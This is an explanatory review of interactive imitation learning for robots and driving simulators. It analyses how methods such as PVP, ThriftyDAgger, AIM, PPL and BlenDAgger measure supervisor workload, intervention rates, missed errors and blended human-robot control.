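The students found HACO much more stressful than IWR, rating them 2.3 and 4.5 on a scale where lower scores mean more stress. Yet the human was in control for only 48% of the steps with HACO, compared with 79% with IWR. This suggests that driving was not the tiring part of the job.

Peng and colleagues attribute this to the way HACO drives. A HACO policy draws its actions partly at random, so the car jitters and sometimes veers without warning. The students said random policies were exhausting because noisy actions are hard to monitor and correct. The researchers responded to those complaints by designing PVP to always pick the action with the highest value.

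Randomness is probably only part of the explanation. In CARLA, another driving simulator, a random version of PVP needed 12,300 steps of human control instead of 6,600, and its success rate fell from 73% to 20%, though that version also used a different underlying learning algorithm. But when the researchers removed the randomness from HACO, its success rate fell from 40% to 20%, and the human drove slightly more. Their second explanation is that HACO sets no limit on its values, so it learns people's most extreme steering movements too strongly. On a straight road, HACO's steering became less stable as training went on. None of these trials included a stress rating, so the link between jitter and stress is based on the students' comments. A direct test would have students supervise the same policy with and without added jitter.

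The comparison between the two tables has its own weaknesses. The MetaDrive rates for HG-DAgger, IWR and HACO have no reported spread, which in this study indicates a single run each. These rates also apply only to the keyboard, whereas the ratings don't distinguish between devices. With a gamepad, HACO's intervention rate was 0.71, close to IWR's 0.79. In CARLA, the human drove 4,800 of 24,000 steps with HACO, 5,700 with IWR and 6,600 with PVP, so PVP needed the most human control of the three despite having the most relaxed rating.

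A bigger problem is that the published rates for HG-DAgger and IWR probably count recorded driving as human control, although nobody was supervising a learning car during it. Li and colleagues found that both methods needed training before supervision began, so they first trained each policy on 30,000 steps of recorded human driving and then added rounds of 5,000 supervised steps. Peng and colleagues used that project's code for baselines in MetaDrive. They list totals of 51,000 steps for HG-DAgger and 45,000 for IWR, compared with 40,000 for HACO and PVP. IWR's total is exactly 30,000 plus three rounds of 5,000.

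Subtracting 30,000 steps from both the human's steps and the total changes the picture:

| Method | Published rate | Rate without the recorded driving | Stress rating (high = relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 0.48 | 0.48 | 2.3 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.76 | 0.43 | 3.2 |
| IWR | 0.79 | 0.39 | 4.5 |
| PVP | 0.37 | 0.37 | 4.7 |

With IWR, for example, the human drove 35,800 of the 45,000 total steps, or 5,800 of 15,000 after the adjustment. On the adjusted figures, the methods that needed more human control were also more stressful, in the same order. The adjustment is inferred from the totals, but it is consistent with a later experiment. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students again trained cars in MetaDrive, for 10,000 steps per run. The intervention rate was 0.63 with HACO, 0.52 with IWR and 0.49 with PVP. The earlier study is therefore poor evidence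 that people can find a method more stressful even when they drive less.

On the adjusted figures, HACO's intervention rate is only nine percentage points above IWR's, but their stress ratings differ by more than half the length of the scale. This may be partly because the rate does not show how many times people took over. In 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.48 could mean four takeovers of 12 seconds each or 48 takeovers of one second each, and a car that jitters is likely to cause the second pattern. HACO also learns better from frequent, short takeovers. When Li and colleagues had people intervene less often but for longer, the success rate was 40%, compared with 83% in the main experiment.

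The 2025 experiment provides another hint that people respond to more than danger. In some runs, the researchers replaced the student with a trained driving program that took over only when the car's predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow. With this supervisor, the intervention rates were nearly identical, at 0.27 for IWR, 0.26 for HACO and 0.25 for PVP. The students intervened about twice as much, and their rates varied by method. Jitter could explain the difference, although the program's corrections also differed from a person's, which affects what the car learns.

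A lower intervention rate also does not always mean better driving. PVP without temporal-difference learning had an intervention rate of 0.34, slightly below the full method's 0.37, but it succeeded on only 22% of test drives. In CARLA, PVP without balanced batches needed less than half as much human driving as the full method but succeeded less than half as often.

Later work from the group still relies on such counts. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* concludes that its method reduces the expert's cognitive load, but its evidence is the amount of human driving, not ratings. The method's display also shows the car's predicted path and updates it every second, which gives the supervisor something extra to watch. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) counts as effort every step the expert has to monitor. By that measure,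 a 40,000-step session takes the same effort with HACO as with PVP.

### How good the three questions are

Some evidence suggests that the students answered carefully. Their performance ratings put the four methods in the same order as the success rates on the MetaDrive test roads, which the students had not used for training. A perfect match would happen by chance once in 24 times. The match is worse in CARLA, because HACO had the lowest success rate there. The students also rated HG-DAgger a full point below HACO on performance but almost a point above it on stress, so they were not simply giving high marks to the methods they liked.

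The wording of the questions is a bigger concern. Each question comes with examples, and the example of good compliance is a car that drives so much like the student that the student doesn't need to take over. A student who follows this example will give a lower compliance score after taking over often, so compliance ratings and intervention rates would agree partly because of the instructions.

The stress question has a similar flaw. It lists an "oscillating trajectory" and unexpected behaviour as sources of tiredness, the same faults that Peng and colleagues use to explain HACO's poor score. A student who had just supervised a jittery car would have read that jitter is tiring immediately before giving a rating. The explanation may well be right, but the rating isn't independent evidence for it. An open question about what made the session tiring, asked before any examples were given, would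 have produced more convincing evidence.

Two of the items each combine two questions. The performance item covers both whether the car learns fast and whether it performs well, so a car that improves slowly but ends up excellent could get a 2 or a 5, depending on which one the student rates. The stress item combines fatigue with stress, which can move in opposite directions. An hour with a car that almost never errs may be tiring because it is dull, while ten minutes with an erratic car may be stressful but not tiring. The difference matters for oversight because a tired supervisor may stop looking at the road, while a stressed one may take over too often.

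Compliance is also hard to separate from skill. Suppose the student wants to pass the parked van on the left. One car tries to do so and clips the van, while another passes skilfully on the right. Both might score 2 for compliance, because neither did what the student wanted. But the first car needs practice at the manoeuvre, while the second needs to learn what the student prefers. Peng and colleagues' results do show some separation, since HG-DAgger and HACO both scored 3.0 for compliance but differed by more than a point in performance.

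Five raters are too few to detect small differences between methods reliably. If they chose between two methods at random, all five would agree about 6% of the time (2 in 32), so even a unanimous preference would narrowly miss the 5% cutoff that researchers usually use. The large gap between HACO and IWR on stress is more credible than PVP's 0.2-point lead over IWR.

The number of answers behind each average is also unclear. The average of five whole-number answers must be a multiple of 0.2, but five of the twelve averages (3.7, 3.3, 4.5, 2.3 and 4.7) are not. HACO's compliance rating of 3.0 with a spread of 0.2 would need about twenty whole-number answers, nearly all of them 3. The students therefore probably rated each method several times, perhaps once for each task or device. Repeated answers measure each student's opinion more precisely, but they still come from the same five people.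 Peng and colleagues nevertheless present the ratings on their conference poster under the heading "Human Friendly", and cite the MetaDrive table, in which people took over less, as further support.

### The bound on unwanted actions

Peng and colleagues derive their bound on unwanted actions during training by looking at one step at a time. Let $C(s,a)$ equal 1 if action $a$ goes against the person's intention in situation $s$, and 0 if it does not. Let $I(s)$ equal 1 when the person is in control and 0 when the policy is. The policy's action is $\mu(s)$, and $c_h(s)$ is the probability that the person's own action is one they did not intend. An unwanted action can then happen in two ways, and its probability at a given step is

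$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-I(s))\,C(s,\mu(s))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[I(s)\,c_h(s)\big].$$

The first term covers missed interventions, which the researchers assume happen on at most a share $\kappa$ of steps. The second covers the person's own mistakes while driving, and is at most $\epsilon\psi$ if their error rate is at most $\epsilon$ and their intervention rate is $\psi$. The total per step is therefore at most $\kappa + \epsilon\psi$.

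The researchers then add up the steps of a drive, giving step $t$ a weight of $\gamma^t$. The weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the discounted total of unwanted actions, $S$, satisfies

$$S \le \frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights sum to 100, which is what $S$ would be if every action were unwanted. If $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\psi = 0.37$, which is PVP's intervention rate, the person's own mistakes contribute $0.02 \times 0.37 = 0.0074$ per step. With $\kappa = 0.001$, the bound is $0.0084/0.01 = 0.84$, and most of it comes from the person's own driving errors. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the bound is $0.0174/0.01 = 1.74$, and most of it comes from missed interventions. Over a session of 40,000 steps, the same rates per step would allow up to 336 unwanted actions with $\kappa = 0.001$ and 696 with $\kappa = 0.01$.

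Because $S$ is discounted, it mostly reflects the beginning of a drive. At ten steps a second, the weight of a step halves about every seven seconds. The bound applies only during training, while the person is there to intervene, so it does not limit what the finished car does alone.

### Whose situations the error rates describe

The proof needs the error rates to hold when the person and the policy share control. But the two assumptions, as Peng and colleagues write them, average over the situations that come up when the human drives alone, which can be very different. A licensed driver rarely approaches a parked van at speed from a bad angle, but a half-trained policy often does, and the student has to take over at that moment. Ross and colleagues' objection to behavioural cloning applies here to the supervisor.

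Suppose the student errs on 2% of steps when driving alone but on 10% during takeovers, because takeovers start in difficult situations. The second term is then $0.10 \times 0.37 = 0.037$ instead of 0.0074. With $\kappa = 0.001$, the bound should be 3.8 rather than 0.84.

The proof works if $\epsilon$ is the person's error rate during takeovers and $\kappa$ is the rate of missed interventions during shared control. An error rate averaged over all the shared situations would not be enough, because the formula multiplies $\epsilon$ by $\psi$ as if the two were unrelated. If the average were 2%, the rate during takeovers could still be higher. Both $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ therefore have to come from training sessions, and both can change as the policy changes.

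Li and colleagues avoided the mismatch in an earlier bound by assuming that the error rates hold in every situation. That assumption is mathematically sufficient but implausible for a person, who would have to be as reliable in a sudden near-collision as on an empty road.

### What a constant $\kappa$ leaves out

If $\kappa$ is a small constant, the bound always improves as the intervention rate falls. As $\psi$ approaches zero, the bound approaches $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.1 when $\kappa = 0.001$, so a car that nobody corrects would count as almost perfectly aligned.

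But the two rates are connected, because each step where a student fails to take over from a car that is doing something unwanted reduces $\psi$ and increases $\kappa$. If $\psi$ falls from 0.37 to 0.27, the numerator falls by 0.002, and two extra missed interventions per thousand steps are enough to cancel that improvement.

Even an accurate value of $\kappa$ would not show how well the student is watching, because $\kappa$ also depends on how often the car errs. Early in training, the car might attempt something unwanted on 10% of steps, and the student might miss 1% of those attempts, which gives $\kappa = 0.001$. Later, the car might do so on only 1% of steps while the student misses 10% of the attempts. $\kappa$ is still 0.001, although the share of errors missed has grown tenfold. This pattern is realistic, because people tend to miss rare errors more often the longer they watch. To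 assess the quality of oversight, researchers need the share of errors missed as well as the number missed per step.

Both figures could come from a recording of the session. The student would review a sample of steps and mark each unwanted action, whether or not they had intervened at the time. The student should do this because $C$ depends on their own intention, though they may judge the car differently in hindsight. The sample has to be fairly large. Among 1,000 randomly chosen steps, a $\kappa$ of 0.001 would mean one missed intervention on average, and a $\kappa$ of 0.01 would mean ten. With a $\kappa$ of 0.001, a sample of a few hundred steps would often contain none, so an inattentive supervisor of a good car could appear to have missed nothing.

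## Letting the robot decide when to ask for help

The students who trained cars with PVP had to watch the whole session. Robot gating removes that duty, because software in the robot calls the supervisor when the robot needs help. In 2021, Hoque and colleagues tested an early method of this kind, ThriftyDAgger, by having ten people each supervise three simulated robots. They compared it with two other robot-gated methods and with the human-gated HG-DAgger.

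### Two triggers and a budget

Each robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. It started with a policy trained on 30 human demonstrations.

ThriftyDAgger's first trigger for asking for help is novelty. Five neural networks learn the task, each from a different random resample of the human's data. The actions they propose differ more in situations that the data cover poorly. The novelty score is the variance of the proposed actions, averaged over the components of the action, such as sideways movement and rotation.

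A robot can also fail in a familiar situation, for example with the ring wedged against the side of the cylinder. The second trigger, risk, covers these cases. Another network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the chance that the robot will finish the task if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carries on by itself. (The estimate discounts later success, but only by about 2% over a full attempt.) With $\pi(s)$ as the robot's own choice of action, the robot calls when

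$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta \quad \text{or} \quad 1 - Q(s,\pi(s)) > \beta.$$

The supervisor sets a budget $\alpha$, the share of time steps at which the robot should call for help, instead of choosing $\delta$ and $\beta$ directly. The software ranks the situations the robot has visited by novelty and by risk, and sets each threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of them lies above it. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 1,000 visited situations, the ten most novel and the ten riskiest would trigger a call. The robot takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its risk has fallen below the median.

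These thresholds are relative to the robot's own history. If 60 of the 1,000 situations were leading to failure, the risk trigger would still select ten, and a nearly perfect robot would also ask for help in its ten riskiest. The budget therefore reflects how available the supervisor is, not how much help the robot needs.

The budget also limits the number of calls but not the work that follows each one. In a ThriftyDAgger training run of 10,000 steps with $\alpha = 0.01$, the human intervened 84 times but was in control for about 4,150 steps, or 42% of the run. With HG-DAgger, the human intervened 124 times and was in control for about 1,700 steps, or 17%. The extra work did produce a better robot, as the ThriftyDAgger policy completed 73 of 100 attempts alone after training, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger.

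### Three robots and a memory game

The ten participants were between 18 and 37 years old, and some knew nothing about robotics. In the three robot-gated conditions, they played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards. Hoque and colleagues chose it to represent work that needs continuous focus, such as writing a paper. When a chime sounded, the participant switched screens, helped the robots in the order they had called, and returned to the cards once no robot was waiting. In the HG-DAgger condition, participants played no game and instead watched all three robots, stepping in when they thought it would help.

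Everyone tried all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each, which took between ten and thirteen minutes. The table gives the averages.

| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Rings threaded by the three robots | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
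| Seconds spent operating a robot | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Length of session in seconds | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots threaded 80% more rings than with the next best method, and the participants found 58% more pairs. The robots probably did better because they timed their requests for help better, since the robots in all four conditions started from the same demonstrations.

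At the end, participants rated the mental demand and frustration of each method from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), using two items from the NASA-TLX. They gave ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger similar ratings on both items, and rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and frustrating. Hoque and colleagues chart these ratings but report no statistical test.

Rating all four methods side by side helps people use the scale consistently. But a participant who began with HG-DAgger had to remember it after half an hour of other conditions, and may have remembered mainly how many rings the robots had threaded. The two items also omit time pressure, which a chime in the middle of a card game might well create. The more recent *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) administers the NASA-TLX after each trial, which reduces the memory problem. But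 its participants all operate the trash-collecting robots remotely first, then help them on demand, and finally leave them to work alone, so practice and fatigue could affect the comparison.

### The cost of watching and the cost of switching

Two conditions in the ThriftyDAgger study, HG-DAgger and LazyDAgger, are similar enough to separate the burden of watching robots from the burden of intervening. They had almost the same number of interventions, similar numbers of human actions and the same number of threaded rings. Yet participants found HG-DAgger more demanding and more frustrating, even though they had no game to play during it. The main difference is that HG-DAgger required them to watch three robots at once.

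LazyDAgger's burden formula has no term for watching. If each switch of control takes as long as five actions, an intervention counts as ten time units plus the number of actions in it. HG-DAgger then scores 304 and LazyDAgger 320, so the formula ranks HG-DAgger as slightly easier, although people found it harder. The slow display may also have affected their ratings. The HG-DAgger sessions lasted three minutes longer because the computer needed more time to draw three robots, and that delay can be frustrating in itself.

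SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger differ mainly in when they switch control between the robot and the human. Participants performed similar numbers of actions with both, but SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often. They said that with SafeDAgger the robot kept asking for help in very similar situations and that they could make little progress with the cards.

The frequent calls follow from SafeDAgger's design. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict when a simulated car's steering would differ from the driver's by more than a threshold, which they set so that about a fifth of the first training examples counted as unsafe. The robot uses the same threshold to hand over control and to take it back. If its predicted error hovers around that threshold, it can call for help, get a correction or two,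 resume and call again almost at once.

In LazyDAgger, the robot asks for help when the predicted difference between its action and the human's rises above one threshold, and resumes control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. While the human is in control, the software can compare the two actions directly instead of relying on a prediction that may be wrong.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with ten trials per method. With SafeDAgger's rule, control switched 53 times, the human performed 34 actions and two trials succeeded. With LazyDAgger's rule there were 21 switches, 43 human actions and eight successes. If $L$ is the time per switch, measured in actions, the two methods cost the same when

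$$53L + 34 = 21L + 43,$$

which gives $L = 9/32$, or about 0.28. LazyDAgger takes less of the person's time whenever a switch lasts longer than that. On three simulated walking and running tasks, the break-even values were 0, 4.3 and 7.6 actions. Someone who has to stop writing and walk across a room will exceed all of them, but someone already holding the controls may not, and for that person SafeDAgger's short interventions could be cheaper.

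The card game gives a rough check on how much the interruptions disrupted participants. Subtracting the time spent operating robots leaves 165 seconds for the game with SafeDAgger, 194 with LazyDAgger and 260 with ThriftyDAgger. Participants found 6.4, 6.5 and 7.6 pairs per minute of that time, respectively. SafeDAgger's extra interruptions therefore barely slowed play, and its players found fewer pairs mostly because they had less time. Much of ThriftyDAgger's advantage likewise came from leaving more time for the game. If these averages are a fair guide, the frustration ratings reflect a burden of switching that hardly appears in the game scores.

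### Learning when a person would step in

ThriftyDAgger's triggers do not depend on what the supervisor considers worth correcting. AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism), the method in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, tries to learn this from the supervisor's corrections. Like PVP, which the same group developed, AIM trains a network to assign values to actions, but it reverses the signs, so a high value means that the person would probably step in.

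Let $a_h$ be the human's recorded action in situation $s$, and $a_r$ the action that the robot would currently choose there. Training pushes the value of the human's action towards −1. It pushes the value of the robot's action towards +1, but only if the two actions differ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$J_{AIM} = \mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,a_h)+1)^2 + f(a_r,a_h)\,(Q(s,a_r)-1)^2\right],$$

where $f$ is 1 if $\lVert a_r - a_h\rVert^2 > \epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the person once steered left around a parked van and the car would still drive straight at it. Training raises the value of driving straight, so the car learns to call there. Once the car has learned to steer left, $f$ becomes 0 and the upward push stops.

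Temporal-difference learning then spreads these values to situations in which nobody has intervened, so the car can call for help before an error occurs. Without this step, the trained car's success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.57. As with ThriftyDAgger, the threshold is set by ranking, and the car calls for help when an action's value would be in the top 5% of the values for its past situations.

That threshold doesn't guarantee that calls for help will eventually stop, but they did on a simple test road with traffic cones and one roadblock. After 2,000 training steps, the AIM car called only near the obstacles, and after 4,000 it didn't call at all. The ThriftyDAgger car called almost continuously along the straight for the first 2,000 steps and still called near the obstacles after 4,000.

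### What counts as an expert's step

The main comparison took place in MetaDrive, with a limit of 2,000 "expert-involved steps", meaning steps that the expert has to monitor. AIM reached a success rate of 0.82, close to the expert's 0.84. ThriftyDAgger reached 0.58 and PVP reached 0.62.

Here, a step spent watching the car counts as much as a step spent driving it. PVP's expert has to watch throughout, so its training ended after 2,000 steps in the simulator, about 400 of which the expert drove. AIM's expert is involved only after a call for help, so its training lasted about 7,700 steps. The expert drove 1,900 of these, and the car drove nearly all the rest unwatched. Much of AIM's advantage over PVP therefore comes from learning from almost four times as much driving.

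If watching takes a fraction $w$ of the effort of driving, PVP's expert expends $400 + 1{,}600w$ units of effort and AIM's expends 1,900. AIM therefore required more effort than PVP if $w$ is below 0.94, though it also produced a better car. The case for AIM is much stronger in a second task, finding a way through a series of rooms. Its expert acted for only 400 steps, and AIM would have required less effort than PVP even if watching took just a tenth of the effort of acting. AIM also had a higher success rate, 0.63 compared with 0.34.

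In MetaDrive, AIM and PVP needed comparable numbers of demonstrations for the same amount of simulated driving. After about 5,000 steps, their cars also departed from the expert's actions about equally often in dangerous moments. AIM therefore mostly reduces watching, and the value of that reduction depends on $w$. The participants who supervised three robots with HG-DAgger evidently found watching hard work, but one car is easier to watch than three robots. The accounting also leaves out the effort of being on call and of switching.

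The study did not measure $w$, because the expert was a neural network trained for 20 million steps. The paper states that it includes no user study. Its claims of reduced cognitive effort are therefore predictions about people, based on step counts.

### Showing the supervisor where the car is heading

The same group tried another way to ease human-gated supervision in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. With its method, PPL, the person still watches all the time, but the screen shows the car's predicted path for the next second. Dots along the path are green if the path is safe and red if it leads to a collision.

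PPL also learns more from each correction. If the student steers left while the policy proposes driving straight, the software records a preference for steering left in the current situation and in the next four predicted ones. For each recorded situation $s$, with $a^+$ as the student's action and $a^-$ as the policy's, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(b\log \pi(a^+|s) - b\log \pi(a^-|s)\big),$$

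where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses $a$, $b$ is a constant (0.1 here), and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the policy comes to favour the student's action. A second term trains the policy to copy the student's driving directly. Extending a correction too far ahead makes the car worse, because the right response to a van now may be wrong a second later.

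With real people, PPL needed 2,900 human steps out of 10,000 and reached a success rate of 0.76, while PVP needed 4,900 and reached 0.46. The claimed fall in cognitive load is an inference from these counts, because the protocol for the five students covers practice, instructions and rest but no workload rating.

The counts also cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the learning rule. When a program replaced the students, removing the preference term cut the success rate from 0.81 to 0.42 and raised the expert's steps only from 1,800 to 2,000, so the learning rule explains much of the improvement in driving. The program didn't need the display's coloured dots, so this test doesn't measure whether they help a person. In a direct test, people would use the same learning method with and without the display, and researchers would collect workload ratings and count missed errors.

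Low counts can also result from early failure. A robot that drops the ring after two seconds and ends the attempt needs little help. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), which measures NASA-TLX ratings alongside task success, warns that shorter trials or fewer actions can reflect such failures. PPL avoids this problem by fixing the total at 10,000 steps, and the ThriftyDAgger study reports its main training averages for successful attempts only.

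### Programs in place of people

Researchers often replace the human supervisor with a program because experiments with people are slow and their results vary. In 2016, Zhang and Cho wrote that answering constantly exhausts a human operator, but the driver in their experiments was a rule-based controller that knew the position of every nearby car and could take control 30 times a second. They also tested a version that predicted errors one second ahead and found a similar trend. The warning makes the method more realistic, but one second is not long for someone whose attention is on another task, such as a card game.

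In PPL's experiments, students who supervised human-gated methods drove about twice as much as the program used in their place. The table lists those figures, as steps driven out of 10,000, with the success rates of the trained cars and the results for two robot-gated methods, ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger. EnsembleDAgger requests help when several versions of the policy disagree.

| Method | Who decides | Steps driven by students | Steps driven by program | Success with students | Success with program |
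|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | Supervisor | 4,900 | 2,500 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| IWR | Supervisor | 5,200 | 2,700 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| HACO | Supervisor | 6,300 | 2,600 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| EnsembleDAgger | Robot | 3,800 | 3,200 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 3,200 | 2,900 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

With the two robot-gated methods, students drove only 10% to 20% more than the program, presumably because the software controlled the timing. The program therefore mainly understated the human effort that human-gated methods require. PVP needed fewer expert steps than ThriftyDAgger with the program but many more with students, for almost the same success rate. This suggests that simulated experts can make robot gating look less attractive than it is.

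A rule for when a robot should ask for help can look more useful than it is if it isn't compared with asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, designed a robot arm that asks for help only when its learning stalls or gets worse. With a simulated helper, it learned to pick up a cube every time while using about half as many queries as an arm that always asked. But an arm that asked at random, at nearly the same rate, did just as well. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the simplicity of the task, and argue that their method avoids bursts of questions that would tire a person. Neither the ThriftyDAgger study nor the AIM study includes a comparison with random asking.

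### Errors that trigger no call

A supervisor who waits for a chime will miss any error that doesn't trigger one. In the fabric experiment, both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's eight occurred because the robot did not ask for help even though its action was far from what the human would have done. In the ring task, the trained LazyDAgger robot succeeded in only 11 of 20 attempts, even with a human ready to help.

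ThriftyDAgger did much better, succeeding in all 20 attempts, as did HG-DAgger with a person watching. But 20 attempts is a small sample, and a robot that fails one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of succeeding in all of them. During training, when the policy was weaker, all 83 attempts succeeded under HG-DAgger with a person watching, while 10 of 86 failed under ThriftyDAgger. Some of those 10 may have run out of time, but a person who is watching can step in without waiting for the robot to ask.

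Those 83 successes, however, came from an expert watching one robot. When the ten participants had to watch three, the robots threaded only 5.1 rings, compared with 9.2 when ThriftyDAgger called for help. People miss things when their attention is divided, so letting the robot decide when to ask for help becomes more attractive as the number of robots grows.

ThriftyDAgger defines risk as the chance of not finishing the task, so some unwanted behaviour would not trigger a call even if the risk estimate were perfect. A robot that threads the ring but scrapes it across the table has a low risk score, and if it does this consistently, the behaviour is not novel either. The supervisor, busy with the cards, would never learn about the scratches. AIM learns from people's corrections, so it could in principle learn that they object to scraping. But after the first two drives, the car receives new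 human actions only when it calls. If it wrongly gives an action a low value, it doesn't call and gets no correction, so the mistake can persist.

This also affects what a rating of perceived alignment would mean. AIM's expert drove about 1,900 steps, mostly after calls, while the car drove about 5,800 alone. A human in that position might judge the car too harshly because they would see it mainly when it was in difficulty, or too kindly because they would miss any misbehaviour that didn't trigger a call. Showing the supervisor a few short, randomly chosen clips of unsupervised driving would help with both problems and let researchers estimate how many unwanted actions trigger no call. However, it would bring back some of the watching that robot gating was meant to remove.

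Even a well-timed request for help works only if the robot can wait for a response. In the ring task, the simulation paused until the person pressed a key, and LazyDAgger's formal problem statement also assumes that the task can stop while control switches between the robot and the person. A robot arm holding a ring can usually stop, but a car approaching a parked van at speed can't wait while a supervisor who has been looking at cards works out what is happening and starts to steer.

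## Blending human and robot control during corrections

Under both human gating and robot gating, the person takes full control during a correction. *BlenDAgger*, a method from Carnegie Mellon University, instead mixes the person's commands with the robot's own. Blending reduced the measured work of making corrections, but people's ratings of how demanding the corrections were did not clearly change.

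### Sharing the controls

As in HG-DAgger, the person decides when to step in. Once they do, the robot arm carries out

$$\pi(x) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_H(x) + \alpha\,\pi_N(o),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the person's command, $\pi_N$ is the policy's, and $\alpha$ is the robot's share of control, from 0 (plain remote control) to 1 (full autonomy). If the person commands a move of 10 mm to the left, the policy would move 4 mm to the left and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the arm moves 7 mm.

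Disagreement, uncertainty and a strong push all shift control towards the person. The software measures agreement $S$ by the angle between the two commands, so $S$ is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The policy's confidence $C$ runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the robot's current view becomes less like its training data. The strength of the person's push on the controller, $M$, also runs from 0 to 1. The robot's share is then

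$$\alpha = f(S,M)\,f(C,M), \qquad f(w,M) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(w-M-0.5)}}.$$

The robot keeps a large share of control only when its policy is confident and the person pushes gently in the direction the policy would already move. For example, when the push is gentle ($M = 0.2$) and confidence is high ($C = 0.9$), the robot's share is 0.84. The share falls to 0.11 if confidence drops to 0.5, and below 0.001 if the person pushes hard ($M = 0.8$) or the policy would move at right angles to the push.

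The software calculates separate shares of control for horizontal movement, height and rotation, because people seldom control all three at once. It also averages each new share with the previous one so that control does not change abruptly. The researchers gave HG-DAgger the same smoothing at the start of a takeover to keep the comparison fair.

In BlenDAgger, the robot's average share of control during interventions was 0.50 with expert operators and 0.57 with novices. This complicates comparing its intervention rates with HG-DAgger's. A step counts as an intervention step whenever the person pushes the controller, but the person then has full control in HG-DAgger, while novices using BlenDAgger had less than half on average.

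On a simulated coffee-making task, a simpler fixed, equal blend produced a robot that succeeded in 15% of attempts after three rounds of training, compared with 27% for BlenDAgger's full formula and 5% for HG-DAgger. The formula's main benefit to the operator is its quick response. The arm typically took 0.20 seconds to come close to the direction and speed the person wanted with BlenDAgger, compared with 1.15 seconds with the fixed blend and 0.15 with HG-DAgger.

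### What experts and novices taught the robot

The researchers tested the method on two real tasks. In one, the arm opens a cupboard, puts a can inside and closes the door. In the other, it scoops almonds into a bag without spilling any. They trained a starting policy for each task on 45 demonstrations, and two expert operators, both among the paper's authors, then corrected it over five rounds of 15 attempts.

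After the last round, the BlenDAgger policy on its own scooped almonds successfully in 50% of attempts, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger. On the cupboard task, the success rates were 70% and 40%. Each rate comes from only 20 attempts, so the cupboard result is 14 successes against 8, but BlenDAgger also had the higher rate in every earlier round of both tasks.

The user study involved 14 people with little experience of robots. The researchers excluded a fifteenth, who reported professional-level experience. Each person did one of the two tasks and used both methods, in counterbalanced order, to correct both the starting policy and a policy that had already received a round of expert corrections. That made four sets of five attempts in a two-hour session. After each set, participants completed the weighted NASA-TLX and rated 12 statements from 1 to 7. The statements formed four scales of three: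 whether participants knew when the robot needed correcting, whether they were willing to intervene, whether the robot helped them make corrections, and how smooth the robot seemed.

The novices' BlenDAgger data improved the policy in both rounds of both tasks, and gave better results than their HG-DAgger data in three of the four comparisons. On the almond task, training on the novices' HG-DAgger data reduced the policy's success rate to zero. The gains from novices' data were smaller than those from experts' data with either method.

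Too little data was probably not the problem. If the participants split evenly between the tasks, they recorded 35 attempts per method and policy on each task, more than twice the experts' 15 per round. Skill is the obvious explanation, but the controllers also differed. The experts used a handheld virtual-reality controller, while the novices used a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that the user pushes and twists.

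Blending may have protected the policy from some of the novices' mistakes. With BlenDAgger, the novices' robots less often entered situations very unlike the training data. The experts' results on this measure were inconclusive, perhaps because experts seldom steer a robot into such situations anyway.

### Reading a Bayes factor

*BlenDAgger* reports its comparisons as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

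$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{the methods differ})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{the methods do not differ})}.$$

A Bayes factor of 3 means that the data are three times as likely if the methods differ as if they don't. The researchers treat factors above 3 as evidence for a difference, factors below 0.333 as evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive.

Multiplying a Bayes factor by the odds you would have given before seeing the data gives the updated odds, which can then be converted to a probability. The last column below starts from even odds.

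| Measure | Bayes factor | Interpretation | Probability of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention steps | 20.5 | Evidence for a difference | 95% |
| Time per successful attempt | 13.3 | Evidence for a difference | 93% |
| Robot helped with corrections | 0.63 | Inconclusive | 39% |
| Willing to intervene | 0.60 | Inconclusive | 38% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 0.54 | Inconclusive | 35% |
| Knew when to correct | 0.43 | Inconclusive | 30% |
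| Perceived smoothness | 0.26 | Evidence against a difference | 21% |

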